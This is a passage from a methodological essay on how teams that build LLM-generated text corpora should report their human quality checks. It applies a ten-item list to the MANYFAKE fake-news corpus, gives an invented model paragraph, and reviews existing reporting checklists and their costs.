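7. The number of undecided texts, what the team did with them, and the error rate with and without them. In a good corpus, undecided texts can outnumber the proven errors.
8. The error rate of the final corpus, with an interval, from a fresh sample. An older sample can't show what the filters missed in unread texts or what later rewriting added.
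9. Any class, language or topic with an unusually high error rate, and the number of texts reviewed in each. An acceptable average can hide a group that is unfit for use.
10. The verdicts themselves, in a file that gives each text's identifier, every reviewer's original verdict, the reason and the evidence. Klie and colleagues likewise suggest publishing the individual annotations along with the adjudicated ones. With this file, others can calculate measures that the team left out, or remove texts by a standard of their own.

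A team that uses an LLM judge should also report how often the judge was right about good and defective texts in a sample that people labelled. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation and found 679 that used LLM judges. Only 37% of those compared the judge with human verdicts. Agreement with people was much weaker for fluency and coherence than for overall quality, so a team that uses a judge to filter for several kinds of defect should report a separate figure for each.

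### The report for MANYFAKE

The table applies the ten items to MANYFAKE, the fake-news corpus from the first section.

| Item | What the paper gives | What a reader can infer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts at each stage | 4,000 seed claims and 6,798 final articles | 1,133 final articles per strategy, on average | Articles generated, removed by each filter, and dropped to balance the topics |
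| Sampling | 80 first drafts per strategy, before filtering and rewriting | The strategies need no weighting, since they are about equally large in the final corpus | How the team chose the 80, and why 80 |
| Reviewers | Two trained researchers who worked independently | Both probably read the same 480 drafts | Their subject knowledge, what their training involved, and whether they were authors |
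| Rubric and sources | A summary of the rubric; permission to use outside fact-checking sites | Much of each generation goal, from the printed prompts | The rubric, a list of sources, and a rule for when to stop searching |
| Agreement | 93.5% raw agreement | 449 agreements and 31 disagreements; a kappa of roughly 0.50 to 0.72 | The four counts, and how the researchers settled disagreements |
| Reasons for rejection | 7 refusals, 7 disclaimers, 17 corrections, 18 unverifiable texts | One reason per text | A rule for texts with several defects |
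| Undecided texts | 18, in a category that the filters did not target | They probably count as failures in the 96% pass rate | Which texts they are, and whether their final versions are in the corpus |
| Final error rate | A 96% pass rate after filtering | 4.0% for the filtered drafts, with an interval of 2.4% to 6.3% | Any rate for the rewritten articles |
| Weak groups | A general warning about subtle distortions and texts that are hard to verify | Nothing reliable | Flags for each strategy and topic |
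| Verdicts | None | Nothing | The whole file |

MANYFAKE reports the sample size, the number of reviewers, a measure of agreement and a count for each reason for rejection. Many of the papers in the surveys lack at least one of these. It also prints its prompts in full, which helps readers judge an article against its goal.

The breakdown by strategy may be the most useful of the missing figures. The best detector that Wang and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash with a medium thinking level, called about 5% of the false statement expansions real, but about 37% of the minor misrepresentations. They conclude that falsehoods are harder to detect when mixed with accurate material, which is probably most of the explanation. But the generating model may have failed to change any fact in some of the minor misrepresentations, in which case the detector was right to call those articles real. If the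 paper reported how many of the 80 drafts reviewed for that strategy had failed alterations, readers could estimate how much of the 37% they account for.

### A model paragraph

The following paragraph covers all ten items for an imaginary corpus about Elmsworth. All the numbers are invented.

> The model wrote 6,000 articles, half meant to be true and half fake. A keyword filter removed 210 and an LLM judge removed 540, leaving 5,250 (2,700 true and 2,550 fake). Appendix A gives the judge's name, its prompt and the counts by class. After the final edit, we drew 500 articles at random, which gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points if 5% are defective. Two trained local journalists, who are not authors, each read all 500 without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's. They followed the rubric in Appendix B and could consult only council records and the newspaper archive.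 Both flagged 12 articles, only the first flagged 6, only the second flagged 5, and neither flagged 477 (raw agreement 97.8%, kappa 0.67). A third journalist settled the 11 disagreements and upheld 6 of the flags. That left 18 flagged articles, classed by main defect as 8 corrections, 4 factual errors, 2 disclaimers and 4 unverifiable articles. The error rate is 2.8% (14 of 500; exact 95% interval 1.5% to 4.7%), or 3.6% if the unverifiable articles count as errors. It was higher for fake articles (10 of 243) than for true ones (4 of 257). We marked the 18 articles but kept them in the corpus, and we have not changed any text since the check. The released files contain every verdict, with reasons and evidence.

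Readers can learn more from this than the team states. The yield was 87.5%. When one journalist flagged an article, the other also flagged it about 69% of the time, so one journalist alone would have missed some of the defects. Readers who consider unverifiable articles unfit for a test can use the 3.6% figure, and those who want only the true articles can see that these are probably cleaner.

The paragraph can't give the filters' recall or the number of good articles they removed, because nobody read the 750 discarded articles. Its error rate also assumes that the journalists' final verdicts were right. A team that had planted errors could add a sentence on how many the reviewers caught.

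### Existing schemes

Klie and colleagues give the most specific advice on sample size. They suggest inspecting at least 500 items of the final dataset, or all of it if it is smaller, and reporting a confidence interval. They chose 500 because 456 items give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points when the true error rate is 5%. If reviewers found 25 errors in 500 texts, the exact confidence interval would run from 3.3% to 7.3%.

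A sample of 500 texts gives estimates that are precise enough to describe a corpus as a whole, but often not its parts. If the sample were split evenly among six strategies, as in MANYFAKE, each would have only about 83 texts. A team that publishes results for each class should decide how many texts to sample from each one.

A larger sample also can't make up for a lax standard. TACRED is a dataset of sentences labelled with the relationship between two people or things. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Another team later inspected every item and put the error rate at 23.9%. Klie and colleagues use this case to argue for larger samples, but the sample's size doesn't explain the gap. Finding 20 errors in 300 items gives a confidence interval of about 4% to 10%, and at a true rate of 23.9%, a random sample of 300 should have contained about 72 errors. The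 original inspectors must have overlooked many errors, used a looser definition, or looked at an unrepresentative sample. If they had published their rubric and 300 verdicts, others could have found out which.

Klie and colleagues also advise against reporting raw agreement alone, which is what the MANYFAKE paper does. Their advice is mainly about labels that people add to existing texts, so a team with a generated corpus also has to report the number of refusals, corrections and filtered texts.

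The categories in DataRubrics, the scheme by Winata and colleagues, make it easy to compare many datasets, but someone has to read each paper correctly to assign them, and even two experts often failed to do so. A paper that clearly states who did what at each stage would be harder to misclassify. The categories also don't replace counts, because two datasets can both have "human quality control" when people read 50 texts in one and 5,000 in the other.

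In 2022, conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist, which prompts authors to reflect on their data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting improved afterwards by scoring each task on the share of applicable details that the paper reported. Scores had been rising since 2018. They rose slightly further in 2022 and then grew more slowly than before, so there is no sign that the checklist caused a substantial immediate improvement. It may have formalised habits that were already spreading, partly because another major conference, NeurIPS, had introduced a similar checklist in 2021.

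The share of tasks with usable published guidelines rose from 20% in 2018–2021 to 40% in 2022–2025, and the share with a measure of agreement rose from 34% to 42%. The share with a stated method for settling disagreements hardly changed, going from 23% to 24%. Mei and colleagues point out that authors complete such checklists themselves and that peer reviewers rarely audit the answers. The answers would be easier to audit if authors had to enter the actual counts instead of stating whether the paper includes them.

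Some schemes include details that are not among the ten items, such as ethical approval and reviewers' pay, age and nationality. Ethical approval and pay matter for the fair treatment of reviewers. Personal background matters when reviewers judge something subjective, such as whether a text is offensive, but it seldom helps to interpret the number of wrong dates in a set of news articles. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also warn against pressing teams to collect sensitive personal data without a good reason.

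### Cost and space

A longer report takes more time and space. Mei and colleagues accept that teams working quickly may reasonably put speed ahead of thorough reporting, but they want basic documentation whenever people evaluate texts, and an open statement of what the team left out.

Most of the ten items are facts the authors already have. A filtering program can count what it removes, and the reviewers' spreadsheet contains the agreement table, the reasons for rejection and the undecided texts. Comparing an LLM judge with human evaluators often needs no new data either. Yang and colleagues found 179 papers that used both but did not compare them. In 76% of these, the judge and the people had assessed at least one of the same qualities, so the authors could probably have compared them using scores they already had.

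The fresh sample is the exception, because checking every claim in 500 finished articles would cost about $9,600 per reviewer at the rates estimated earlier. A team can avoid paying for two rounds by doing its main human check last, or it can cut the cost by checking only the claims that determine the label. If it can afford neither, it should state that the final corpus has no measured error rate, so that readers don't apply an earlier pass rate to texts that have since changed.

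Lack of space is a weaker objection. The model paragraph above takes up about half a page, and the rubric and the verdicts can go into an appendix or a data file. The file can leave out the reviewers' names and the articles, so a team that restricts access to a fake-news corpus to prevent misuse can still release it. Readers also need to be able to find the file where the paper says it is. Klie and colleagues could not locate the supplementary material that several papers referred to.

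Mei and colleagues show how little space these details take by describing their own study in one example paragraph, but its figures differ from those in their methods section. For yes-or-no questions, the example paragraph gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54, while the methods section gives 81% and 0.51. For multiple-choice questions, the kappas are 0.25 to 0.3 in one and 0.46 to 0.52 in the other. Teams can avoid such discrepancies by using a script to calculate every published figure from the released verdicts, and publishing the script too.

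Careful reporting can also put a team at a disadvantage, because admitting to 14 defects in 500 texts may look worse than giving a pass rate of 99% and no details. Journals and conferences can fix this by asking everyone for the same figures. Desai and colleagues call on journals to write such rules for research that uses LLMs to measure things, and compare the rules to the existing expectation that survey researchers report their questions and sampling procedures.
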